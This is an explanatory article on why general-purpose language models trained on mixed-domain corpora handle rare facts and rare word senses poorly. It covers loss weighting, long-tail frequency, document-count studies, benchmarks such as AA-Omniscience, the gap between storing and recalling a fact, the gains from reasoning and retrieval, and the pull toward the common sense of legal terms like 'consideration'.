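# Rare domain knowledge in general-purpose language models and the limits of mixed-domain training

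## What a model learns from a mixture of domains

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a corpus, a very large collection of writing, and it then answers questions or continues passages by producing likely text piece by piece. The corpus for a general-purpose model contains many kinds of writing, such as web pages, academic papers, computer code, encyclopedias and court opinions, in very unequal shares. Most specialised knowledge, such as the interactions of a seldom-prescribed drug or the meaning of an ordinary word in contract law, takes up a tiny part of the whole. Whether training on such a mixture makes a model reliable in every part of it, or mainly in the large parts, depends largely on what the training procedure optimises, which fairly simple arithmetic can explain.

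### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

Before training, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A path to natural language through tokenisation and transformers* (Berman and Stapleton, 2026) describes the usual method, byte-pair encoding. The method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours into a new symbol. Common words end up as single tokens, while a rare drug name usually stays in several fragments.

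Most current models learn by next-token prediction. At each position, the model takes the preceding tokens as input and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Some older models, including the BERT and RoBERTa models used in many early domain studies, learn by masked-word prediction, in which the procedure hides a random selection of tokens and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. Neither method requires hand-labeled text.

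Loss measures how well a model predicts text. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. A token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a token with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The model's loss on a text is the average over all its tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, the same uncertainty as an even choice among seven or so tokens. Perplexities per token are best compared between models with the same vocabulary. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) includes this control in its benchmark of 546 separate domains of English text and code.

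Language models are trained in stages, and the first, pretraining, is by far the largest. Olmo 3, an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has a pretraining mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by a stage of only 100 billion (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Such an intermediate stage is called midtraining, which Liu, Neubig and Xiong define in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) as training on a blend of specialised and general text. Continued pretraining, also called domain-adaptive pretraining, keeps the same prediction task but typically switches entirely to text from one domain. Liu and colleagues treat it as the limiting case of midtraining, with no general text. Fine-tuning comes last and uses a much smaller dataset for a particular task, such as questions paired with example answers.

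### The corpus as a weighted sum

Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, use "domain" for a distribution over language that characterises a topic or genre. Biomedical papers and product reviews are both domains in this sense. Domains can overlap. In the paper's comparison of the 10,000 most frequent words in product reviews and in news, excluding words like "the", the two lists had 40% in common.

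Topic and genre also vary separately. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a web corpus of 200 billion tokens by 24 topics and, independently, by 24 formats, and found that a page's topic gives little information about its format. For example, a research paper on fraud and a law firm's blog post on fraud have the same topic but different formats. So any list of domains depends on how one chooses to divide the corpus. The arithmetic below works for any such division, as long as each piece of text belongs to exactly one domain.

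Suppose domain d supplies a fraction w_d of the training tokens, with all the fractions adding up to 1, and write p_d for the distribution of text within it. The corpus as a whole then has the distribution

p(text) = Σ_d w_d · p_d(text)

where the sum runs over the domains. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, set up the problem in this way and define the training loss as the expected loss on text drawn from the mixture. An expectation over a mixture is the weighted average of the expectations over its parts. If L_d is the model's loss on domain d, the total is therefore

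L = Σ_d w_d · L_d

with the same weights as before.

Suppose a domain has 1% of the tokens and its loss falls from 3 nats to 2, while the loss everywhere else stays at 2. Within the domain this is a huge improvement, with perplexity dropping from 20 to 7.4. But the total loss falls by only 0.01, from 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 3 = 2.01 to 2.00. An improvement of about 0.0101 nats across the other 99% of the corpus, which no user would notice, would lower the total by just as much.

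A share near 1% is realistic for a specialised source. The figures below come from *Olmo 3*, and the pool shares are calculated from its token counts. The pool is the text the developers collected and cleaned, and the mix is what they drew from it for training.

| Source | Share of pool | Share of training mix | Fall in total loss if this source's loss falls by 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.761 |
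| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.136 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.89% | 0.069 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.56% | 0.026 |
| arXiv papers | 0.2% | 0.86% | 0.0086 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.0004 |

This mix is still in use. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study of a different kind of language model, trains on it with the same source weights. The two middle columns show that Olmo's developers partly chose these weights. They repeated documents from some sources and dropped documents from others, which roughly quadrupled the shares of code and arXiv papers.

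A domain that makes up 1% of the training mixture still affects what the model learns. A model that reached the lowest possible loss in every domain would also have the lowest possible total loss, whatever the weights. The weights matter when a resource such as training steps or model capacity is limited and improvement in one domain comes at the expense of another. The losses in different domains are also related. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) assumes that domains share a "head" of common skills, such as grammar and basic arithmetic, and differ in their "tails" of specialised skills. Under this assumption, a model can learn the head from text in other domains, but it can learn a small domain's tail only from that domain's text. Dai and Zheng call this an idealisation because real tails overlap somewhat, but in simulations the predictions of their theoretical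 model stayed accurate when up to 40% of the tail skills were common to several domains.

The weighting also affects evaluation results. Ordinary perplexity on a held-out sample of the corpus weights each domain by its share of the corpus, so a failure in a small domain barely changes it. Magnusson and colleagues therefore also report an average that counts every domain equally. On that average, three models trained only on text from web crawls had extreme gaps in particular domains, and the gaps did not always shrink with further training.

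### The long tail

Shares are also unequal at every level below the domain. In Berman and Stapleton's simple form of Zipf's law, a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the thousandth most common word occurs about a thousandth as often as the most common one. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) uses a more general version, in which frequency is proportional to 1/r^α, where r is the rank and the exponent α depends on the data. Real text departs from the curve at both ends. The most common words occur more often than the formula predicts, and the frequencies of the rarest words are irregular, partly because of domain-specific vocabulary and partly because many words occur only once in a given collection.

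If a million distinct items follow the law exactly with α = 1, the top thousand account for 52% of all occurrences. The other 999,000, known as the long tail, account for 48%, although each of them is rare. Documents are distributed across websites in the same way. In the corpus of Wettig and colleagues, about 18,500 sites contributed more than a thousand documents each, and 14.7 million contributed fewer.

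Frequent items also contribute much of the loss. In Magnusson and colleagues' analysis of a model with about 7 billion parameters, 5% of the strings in the vocabulary accounted for roughly half of the total loss on text from 100 large websites. Each of these common strings was easy to predict on average, but they appeared so often that their small losses added up.

Zipf's law makes most terms rare even within their own domain, and mixing domains multiplies that low frequency by the domain's share of the corpus. A technical term that makes up one in ten thousand tokens of a domain with 1% of the corpus, and occurs nowhere else, makes up one in a million tokens overall. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, that would still be almost six million occurrences. For rarer terms the counts do become small, and an individual fact can appear in only a handful of documents.

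### Three kinds of rarity

A rare fact is one that few documents state, such as the year a small town opened its railway station. Researchers usually approximate rarity by counting occurrences. *RPDR* (2026), a study of question answering, classes a question as long-tail if the entity it asks about occurs less often than a chosen threshold. This method is easy to apply, but it measures the rarity of the entity rather than the fact, so an obscure fact about a famous person would count as common.

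A rare topic is one that makes up a small share of the tokens in a corpus. In the web corpus of Wettig and colleagues, health makes up 6.5% of tokens, science and technology 4.1%, and crime and law 3.1%. These categories are broad, and mathematics is only one part of science and technology. A single medical specialty or the procedural law of one state would make up far less. Even within a rare topic, some facts are repeated constantly. For example, nearly every introduction to English contract law explains that a binding promise normally needs consideration.

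In everyday English, "consideration" means careful thought or kindness, but it also has a rarer sense in contract law, where it means something of value given in return for a promise. The word and its tokens are common, so a frequency count of either does not show that the legal sense is rare. Someone has to sort the occurrences by meaning to find that out, which takes much more work than counting strings.

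The literature mostly doesn't distinguish between these and calls them all "long-tail knowledge". In the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (February 2026) use the term for low-frequency information in general, including rare entities, niche expertise, languages with little text online, and historical or cultural facts that few websites cover. They acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition. They hold that low frequency is necessary but not sufficient for something to count as long-tail knowledge, and they add four dimensions that describe where sparsity occurs: linguistic, cultural, domain-specific and temporal. The domain-specific dimension includes procedures and tacit know-how, such as diagnostic workflows, as well as facts that can be stated.

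The scheme covers some quite different problems. Its temporal dimension includes events after the end of a model's training data, which no rebalancing of the old corpus would supply. None of the four dimensions deals specifically with rare senses of common words. Badhe and colleagues also note, more usefully for specialised domains, that a fact that is rare on the web at large may be foundational in materials science or contract law. Rarity is relative to a body of text, so frequency in a web crawl is a poor guide to how much a specialist needs a fact.

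### What "under-represented" can mean

People who call a domain under-represented may mean that it is scarce in the corpus, that the model assigns too little probability to its text, or that the model's parameters store its content poorly. These claims are different, but people often present evidence for one as though it settled the others.

Scarcity is a property of the corpus, and anyone with access to the corpus can measure it. Whether the model assigns too little probability depends on the context. Without any context, a model that matched the corpus perfectly would give text from a 1% domain a total probability of 1%, and that would be correct. With context, its prediction would be

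p(next token | context) = Σ_d P(d | context) · p_d(next token | context)

where P(d | context) is the probability that the passage comes from domain d. Suppose the passage contains a word that is 50 times as likely in the 1% domain as elsewhere. By Bayes' rule the probability of that domain goes from 1% to 34%. A further word of the same kind, independent of the first, takes it to 96%. A few specialist terms are thus enough for an ideal predictor to leave the common domains behind. Real models may fall short of this, but the shortfall has to be shown by experiment, since scarcity alone does not entail it.

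A model can fit two sets of text very differently even when their subject matter overlaps. Magnusson and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters only on C4, a filtered collection of web pages. Its perplexity was 14 on one set of academic papers and 391,171 on another, a set of arXiv papers from a different source. The two sets overlap in content, but the arXiv set contains large amounts of LaTeX, the markup in which many scientists write their papers, and the researchers suspect that C4's filters had removed all such text. Academic subjects were not plentiful in C4 for either set, so the missing format seems to have caused the poor fit on arXiv. They also warn against treating perplexity as a measure of knowledge, because a model can predict the style of a field well and still get its facts wrong.

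Storage is harder to observe. A model can store scarce text very well. Badhe and colleagues cite work on privacy in which rare training examples were the most likely to leak from a model word for word. A model can also store a fact but fail to produce it. According to the survey, some rare facts come out only when the prompt closely resembles the passage in which they appeared during training, so the model answers a slightly different question incorrectly. The procedure that picks each output token can also keep a stored fact out of the output, because common settings discard all but the most likely candidates at every step, and a correct but unusual answer may be among those discarded.

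Scarce training data, poor predictions and failure to store a fact often occur together, and Badhe and colleagues report that, across many studies, accuracy falls as facts get rarer. But a single wrong answer about a rare disease is not enough to identify which of the three caused it. Counting documents tests for scarcity. Measuring the probability of the correct answer in a suitable context tests the predictions, and asking for the same fact in many wordings gives some indication of whether the model has stored it.

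## Rare facts and how often a model must see them

Testing whether models fail on scarce facts in particular requires counting the training documents behind each fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, automated this count over several training corpora and compared the results with how accurately models answered the matching questions. The models they tested date from 2020 to 2022 and are weak by present standards, but the study still matters because most of them had public training text that the researchers could search. Outsiders cannot search the training text of the leading models of 2026.

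### How the counting worked

The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard collections of factual questions. An entity linker, a program that matches names in text to entries in a database, marked the people, places and things in every training document, then in each question and its accepted answers. For a question asking in what city the poet Dante was born, it found Dante Alighieri in the question and Florence in the answer. The count for this question is the number of training documents that mention both. Linking 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

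A document can mention Dante and Florence without stating that he was born there. Kandpal and colleagues therefore took 300 TriviaQA questions and read one randomly chosen document from those counted for each. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. A count of ten may therefore include only three or four documents that give the answer. The researchers also dropped every question with a count of zero because they assumed the linker had failed, so the results do not cover facts that were missing from the corpus.

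It was important to count documents that mention both entities. Across all questions, accuracy also correlated with the number of documents that mention one entity alone, such as Dante or Florence. But this correlation disappeared among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, so a person's fame did not help the model answer questions about obscure facts of their life.

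*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found a similar pattern in more recent models, using 557 questions about institutions and places. In a subset of 78, recognition of an entity correlated strongly with its Wikipedia article's page views (r = 0.774). Prominence helped much more with questions about an entity's name than with questions about its founding year. The paper's explanation is that each fact needs enough mentions of its own, however famous the entity is.

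### From 10 documents to 10,000

Kandpal and colleagues tested the models closed-book, without any documents to consult. Each prompt contained four example questions with answers, and a response had to match an accepted answer exactly. BLOOM-176B, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents in its training data and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. The GPT-Neo family, with up to 20 billion parameters and a different training corpus, followed the same trend. Both model families also followed it on Natural Questions.

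Models did not acquire facts at a fixed number of relevant documents. A thousandfold increase in relevant documents roughly doubled BLOOM-176B's accuracy, and the model still answered a quarter of the questions correctly at the low end of that range. Accuracy at a given number of documents also depended on model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model, which has 560 million parameters.

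### Does scarcity cause the errors?

Kandpal and colleagues used the human annotations in Natural Questions to check whether questions about rare facts are harder. For questions that five people had answered, they scored one person against the other four. Human accuracy was highest on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' trend. The researchers suggest that questions about rare facts are more often simple factoids, and that Wikipedia articles on rare entities are shorter and easier to read.

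The annotators had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, though, so they didn't need to recall the answers. Their scores show that the rare questions were clear and answerable, but not that people would find rare facts easy to recall. Giving the GPT-Neo models the right passage as well made the comparison fairer. Their accuracy then also fell as document counts rose, as it did for people. With the text supplied, the same models no longer struggled on the rare questions, so the wording of the questions was probably not the obstacle.

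In a more direct test, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, the filtered web corpus, for a single pass. They then sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each band of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and deleted every document counted for any of these questions, about 30% of C4. They trained a new model on the rest.

The new model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It scored about the same as the original model on questions that originally had few, because the original model already got most of those wrong. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model needs the relevant documents to answer questions about well-documented facts. It doesn't directly show that adding documents would help a model learn a rare fact, although that is the natural inference.

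The comparison is also confounded because the new model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues therefore looked only at the questions whose documents they had deleted, but shorter training could still explain part of the drop on those. A third model, trained after deleting a random 30% of the corpus, would have separated the two effects. The causal conclusion is still probably right, because the overall decline was slight and the drop on well-documented facts was large.

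### The quadrillion-parameter estimate

Kandpal and colleagues also asked how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. They plotted BLOOM's accuracy on Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 relevant documents against the logarithm of its parameter count. The points lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.98), which they extended to the accuracy of people, or of a strong system trained specifically for question answering.

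The paper gives two estimates of the model size needed to match the human benchmark. The introduction says one quadrillion parameters (10^15), while the detailed analysis says more than one quintillion (10^18) for BLOOM. Both are very long extrapolations. The BLOOM models span a factor of about 300 in size, and the trend would have to continue for a further factor of about 5,700 to reach a quadrillion, or 5.7 million to reach a quintillion. The human benchmark was also demanding for a closed-book model, since the people had the text.

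Kandpal and colleagues judged that a corpus five times larger would usually bring small gains. They also expected more varied sources to add little, because existing corpora already covered much the same facts.

A model with a quadrillion parameters would need 2,000 terabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter, and nobody runs a model that large. If the estimate were a good forecast, closed-book accuracy on obscure facts should still be poor.

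### Specialist facts in 2025 and 2026

The most useful record of progress is AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out ambiguous ones. Each has a short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

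A second model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses with each grade, in that order, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of *non-correct* responses that were wrong answers rather than partial answers or admissions of ignorance. It is easily misread as the share of all responses that were wrong. A net score, 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a), subtracts wrong answers from correct ones.

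When *AA-Omniscience* launched in November 2025, the best accuracy was 39%, and only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude Fable 5.1 later reached 67% on the same 6,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard. The company then replaced the question set. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, drops the ones that had become too easy and is not directly comparable with the original. Most models score lower on it, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67.

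The table shows that the hallucination rate is not very informative without the accuracy. The last column and the rates marked "about" are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Question set | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | about 49% | 31% |
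| Grok 4 | Original | 39% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | 81% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67% | about 73% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12% |

Claude Fable 5.1 has nearly three times the hallucination rate of Claude 4.5 Haiku, yet it gave wrong answers to about the same share of the questions, because it answered far more of them correctly, leaving fewer to get wrong. A model can also have a low rate because it declines to answer. The lowest rate on the original set is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. On v1.1 the lowest is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4.

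No model had the highest net score in every domain at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. An overall score can be a poor guide to one specialty. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. Because the published domain charts scale each domain's scores separately, readers can use them to compare models within a domain but not to judge whether law is harder than health.

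AA-Omniscience differs from the 2023 study in that nobody has counted the documents behind its questions, and a fact that only experts know may still appear in thousands of documents. Jackson and colleagues also used models' results to make sure the questions were hard, which kept the launch scores low by design. But the rise from 39% to 67% happened on the same questions in about a year, with models far smaller than a quadrillion parameters.

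The extrapolation has therefore been a poor forecast, because it described what would happen if only BLOOM's size changed. The largest models that Kandpal and colleagues tested had trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while the Olmo 3 mix runs to trillions, and current models can reason at length before they answer. Size is still linked to factual accuracy, however. Among models with public parameters, Jackson and colleagues found that larger ones were clearly more accurate, although they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

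### The gap between common and rare facts

Higher overall scores could hide an unchanged gap between common and rare facts. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and sampled 200 from each of three groups. GPT-5.4 produced 24% of the reference facts for the least documented group, 29% for the middle group and 39% for the most documented. The share of its statements that were correct changed little, at 76%, 75% and 79%, so it mostly omitted more facts about obscure entities rather than making more errors. DeepSeek V3.2 not only omitted more facts about obscure entities but was also less accurate, with 51% of its statements correct for the least documented group and 63% for the most documented.

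*The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), a test of longer answers, found that in every domain tested, every model's English answers were most accurate about popular entities, less accurate about moderately popular ones and least accurate about rare ones. GPT-5 was the most accurate model at each level of popularity, but its accuracy also fell as entities became rarer.

In medicine, rarity can matter even when the prompt contains the relevant evidence. Badhe and colleagues cite the MIMIC-RD study, in which open models missed about 60% of rare diseases even though the prompt listed the patient's signs and symptoms. In law, they report that even models that do well on bar exam questions often invent information when users ask about local statutes, the procedural rules of lower courts and rarely cited cases.

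*LLMpedia* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, and in a random sample of 1,000, 433 were on subjects with no Wikipedia article. Web searches found usable evidence for 311 of these. On that evidence, 57.6% of the statements were true, 0.6% were false, and the rest could not be settled. The paper argues that benchmarks with fixed questions miss much of what a model has stored about obscure subjects. That may well be right, but a model that chooses its own subjects and statements will tend to write about what it has stored, while a user may need to know about a particular statute whether or not the model has stored it.

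### Stored but not recalled

Kandpal and colleagues measured only whether an answer was right, so their results cannot distinguish a fact the model never stored from one it stored but failed to produce. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate the two. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, collecting eight responses to each prompt.

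To test storage, they gave the model the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. One prompt had the model complete the sentence, and another added a direct question after the same text. A fact counted as stored if most responses to at least one of these prompts were correct. To test recall, they removed the text and asked four questions, two in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two reversed (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). A fact counted as recalled only if most responses to each of the four questions were correct.

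By these definitions, the strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third when they did not reason first. In Google's smaller Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut the share of facts that failed the storage test from 85% to 23%, and recall failures made up a larger share of the remaining errors. Calderon and colleagues conclude that scale mainly improves storage.

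Calderon and colleagues then compared facts from the least viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most viewed fifth. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it had stored, it could directly recall 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, so the gap in recall was about 21 points, compared with 5 points in storage. They interpret this as revising the 2023 account. In their view, the best models now fail on rare facts mostly because they cannot retrieve them from their parameters.

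The definitions exaggerate this contrast somewhat. Storage requires success on either of two prompts and recall requires success on all four, so recall would look worse even if every prompt were equally easy. A model that passed each prompt with probability 90%, independently of the others, would pass the storage test 99% of the time and the recall test only 66% of the time. The "all four" rule also widens differences between groups. If two groups had pass rates of 96% and 89% per question, again assuming independence, their recall rates would be 85% and 63%, almost exactly the gap for Gemini-3-Pro. Prompts about the same fact are not independent, so the true distortion is smaller, but the 21-point gap is still not the difference a user would notice on one question.

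Other results support the distinction more firmly. Nearly all the models found reversed questions harder than direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list. GPT-5, for example, scored 74% on reversed questions and 82.9% on direct ones when it had to produce the answer. A model that had never stored the connection should have struggled with reversed questions in both formats. Changing only the wording made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests, so the failures seem to depend more on the direction of the question and the missing context than on the phrasing.

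These findings all concern Wikipedia, which covers relatively prominent facts and which developers tend to favour when they assemble training data. Calderon and colleagues warn that the findings may not apply to other text. A model could easily fail to learn a local court rule that appears in two scanned documents. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models beyond Wikipedia, with 1,094 closed-book questions drawn from low-exposure web text. Because sources on obscure matters often disagree, the questions test whether a model can give the different verified accounts of a fact.

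### Reasoning before answering

Extra computation might help a model recall a fact that is stored in its parameters. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning before the answer recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of the facts that had failed the storage test. For Gemini-3-Pro, reasoning raised recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular facts by 11.3, which narrowed the gap between them from about 21 points to 12.5.

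It is not obvious why reasoning should help a model recall where a band first played, since the question requires no deduction. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Thinking to Recall*, using models whose reasoning could be switched on and off. They drew up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was correct. Reasoning raised this figure for all three models on both sets of questions, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than simple ones.

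Part of the gain came from computation alone. When the researchers replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Longer filler helped only up to a limit (about 2,000 tokens on the first set) and never matched real reasoning.

Most of the remaining gain came from related facts that the model wrote down before answering. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest to the same model with reasoning switched off, which recovered most of the benefit. The related facts seem to help in a similar way to the Wikipedia passage in the storage test, by restoring some of the context in which the fact first appeared in training.

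The model can also invent these intermediate facts, and when it did, its final answer was much more likely to be wrong. This is a particular concern for rare subjects because the neighbouring facts are likely to be rare too. Further training may provide some of the same benefit without written reasoning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, improved recall when the model had to answer immediately.

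### Looking the fact up

Retrieval finds documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with the question, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it memorized in training. Kandpal and colleagues first tested an ideal version, in which the GPT-Neo models received the 300-word Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, most of all on questions about rare facts.

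A real system has to find the passage itself. The researchers used BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, and gave the model the top three. This improved accuracy at every level of document count, again with the largest gains on rare questions, and removed the sharp drop at the rare end. It also took much less compute than using a model thousands of times larger. But BM25 was somewhat less likely to find the right passage when the fact had few relevant documents in the training corpora, so accuracy still depended mildly on frequency.

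Newer retrieval methods can be worse in this respect. Dense retrievers use a neural network to turn questions and passages into lists of numbers and then look for close matches. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites evidence that they do far worse than BM25 on simple questions about entities and work mainly for entities that were common in their training data. The paper proposes estimating in advance which entities the retriever is likely to miss and correcting for them when building the index.

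A model also has to use retrieved text well, and one that lacks background knowledge may search badly. Jackson and colleagues give the example of acronyms, which a model has to interpret correctly to search for the right thing. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, adding Wikipedia search results and linked pages made the Qwen and Llama models more accurate on rare entities in English, so models that had stored little about a subject could still benefit from retrieved text about it.

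## Rare word senses and why the common reading wins

Language models have to handle rare meanings as well as rare facts, and many rare meanings belong to common words. "Bank" usually means a financial institution or the side of a river. In aviation it is a manoeuvre that tips the aircraft to one side, and in road design it is the slope of the surface through a bend. *An Exploration-Analysis-Disambiguation Reasoning Framework for Word Sense Disambiguation with Low-Parameter LLMs* (2026) gives the aviation and road design meanings as examples of senses rare in everyday use, and notes that models often struggle with less common senses in specialised text.

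A word sense is one of the meanings that a dictionary lists for a word, and the predominant sense is the one the word has most often in a given body of text. Word sense disambiguation is the task of choosing the right sense in context. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2020), in *Moving Down the Long Tail of Word Sense Disambiguation*, write it as a function

f(w, c) = s, where s ∈ S_w

in which w is the word, c is its context and S_w is the list of candidate senses. For English, the list usually comes from WordNet, a lexical database that divides meanings very finely. Kilgarriff, in *I don't believe in word senses*, warns that lexicographers know senses to be "very slippery entities", so test scores depend partly on how the list divides a word.

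### Predominant senses change with the domain

The senses of most ambiguous words differ widely in frequency. *How Dominant is the Commonest Sense of a Word?* (Kilgarriff, 2004) presents a mathematical model of sense frequencies in which very uneven distributions are much more common than even ones, particularly for common words. Blevins and Zettlemoyer report that in SemCor, the largest English corpus with hand-labelled WordNet senses, two of the ten senses of "plant" account for 90% of the word's occurrences, and half never occur.

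The predominant sense can also differ between kinds of text. "Must" can express an obligation ("you must pay by Friday") or a conclusion ("you must be tired"), and "may" can express permission or possibility. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (Başar, Matusevych and colleagues, 2026) cites corpus studies of both words. In mostly written American English, "must" expresses an obligation 84% of the time. In recordings of British mothers talking to two-year-olds, it expresses a conclusion 65% of the time. "May" expresses possibility 83% of the time in the written text, but permission 56% of the time in the recordings. A program that always read "must" as an obligation would be right 84% of the time on the written text and 35% on the recordings.

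When the context didn't settle a word's meaning, many older disambiguation systems fell back on the word's most frequent sense in SemCor. This works well for general text but often fails in a specialised domain, so in the mid-2000s researchers began to estimate predominant senses from unlabelled text in that domain.

### The ideal prediction for a mixed corpus

A language model has no explicit list of default senses, but training on a mixed corpus gives it something similar. Let x be a word together with its context, and let y be its sense. The earlier formula for an ideal predictor then becomes

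p(y | x) = Σ_d p(d | x) · p_d(y | x)

where p_d(y | x) is the probability of the sense within domain d. Bayes' rule gives p(d | x), the probability that the passage comes from that domain:

p(d | x) = w_d · p_d(x) / Σ_k w_k · p_k(x)

The prediction therefore depends on the domain's share of the corpus, w_d, and on how typical the passage is of that domain.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose "consideration" has its contract-law sense in 90% of its uses in legal text and 2% of its uses elsewhere, legal text is 1% of the corpus, and the word is equally frequent in both. With no other cue, the probability of the legal sense is

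0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.029

or about 3%. Now suppose the surrounding words are 100 times likelier in legal text than elsewhere. The odds of legal text go from 1:99 to 100:99, or about 50%, and the probability of the legal sense rises to 46%. If the surrounding words are 1,000 times likelier in legal text, the probability that the passage is legal is 91% and the probability of the legal sense is 82%. The table adds the same calculation for a corpus with ten times as much legal text.

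| How much likelier the context is in legal text | Legal sense, if legal text is 1% of the corpus | Legal sense, if legal text is 10% of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 3% | 11% |
| 100 times | 46% | 83% |
| 1,000 times | 82% | 89% |

The larger share matters most when the cues are weak or moderate. With overwhelming evidence of legal text, both columns approach 90%, the rate within the domain. In this simplified example, context only helps identify the domain, but real context also helps choose between senses within a domain. Training text doesn't label senses either, so a model has to learn them from the words that tend to appear nearby.

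Training favours the common reading because giving it more probability lowers the average loss. When the context gives no cue, a model that gives the legal sense its correct probability of 2.9% has an average loss of 0.13 nats on the choice of sense, compared with 0.69 nats for a model that splits its probability evenly between the two senses.

A system that has to name a single sense favors the ordinary one even more strongly. In the passages where the legal sense has a probability of 46%, it is correct nearly half the time, but a system that picks the more likely sense will always choose the ordinary one. If legal text makes up 1% of the corpus, the context has to be about 119 times more likely in legal text before the legal sense passes 50%.

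### Telling apart the causes of a wrong reading

Suppose a model gives "consideration" its ordinary meaning in a passage where the legal meaning is right. If the passage is short and ambiguous, the ordinary meaning may have been the best prediction for the mixture. If the passage is clearly from a legal text, the model may have failed to identify the domain, so that its p(d | x) for law is too low. Or it may have identified the domain but never learned how lawyers use the word, so that its p_d(y | x) is wrong.

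One answer can't distinguish these cases. For the context that is 1,000 times likelier in legal text, the ideal probability of the legal sense is 82%. A model would give it 10% if it treated the context as only 10 times likelier in legal text, or if it recognised legal text well but had learned that lawyers use the legal sense only 11% of the time.

A test could separate them in stages:

1. Collect passages from inside and outside the domain, have experts label the senses, and compare the model's probabilities with how often each sense is right when the cues are equally strong. If they match, the model is making the correct prediction for the mixture.
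2. If the model's probability for the legal sense is too low, add a sentence stating that the passage comes from a judgment on contract law. In the example, the model that failed to recognise the domain goes from 10% to 90%, while the one that never learned the usage goes only to 11%.
3. Give the model definitions and the same number of examples for every sense. This should help the model that never learned the usage.

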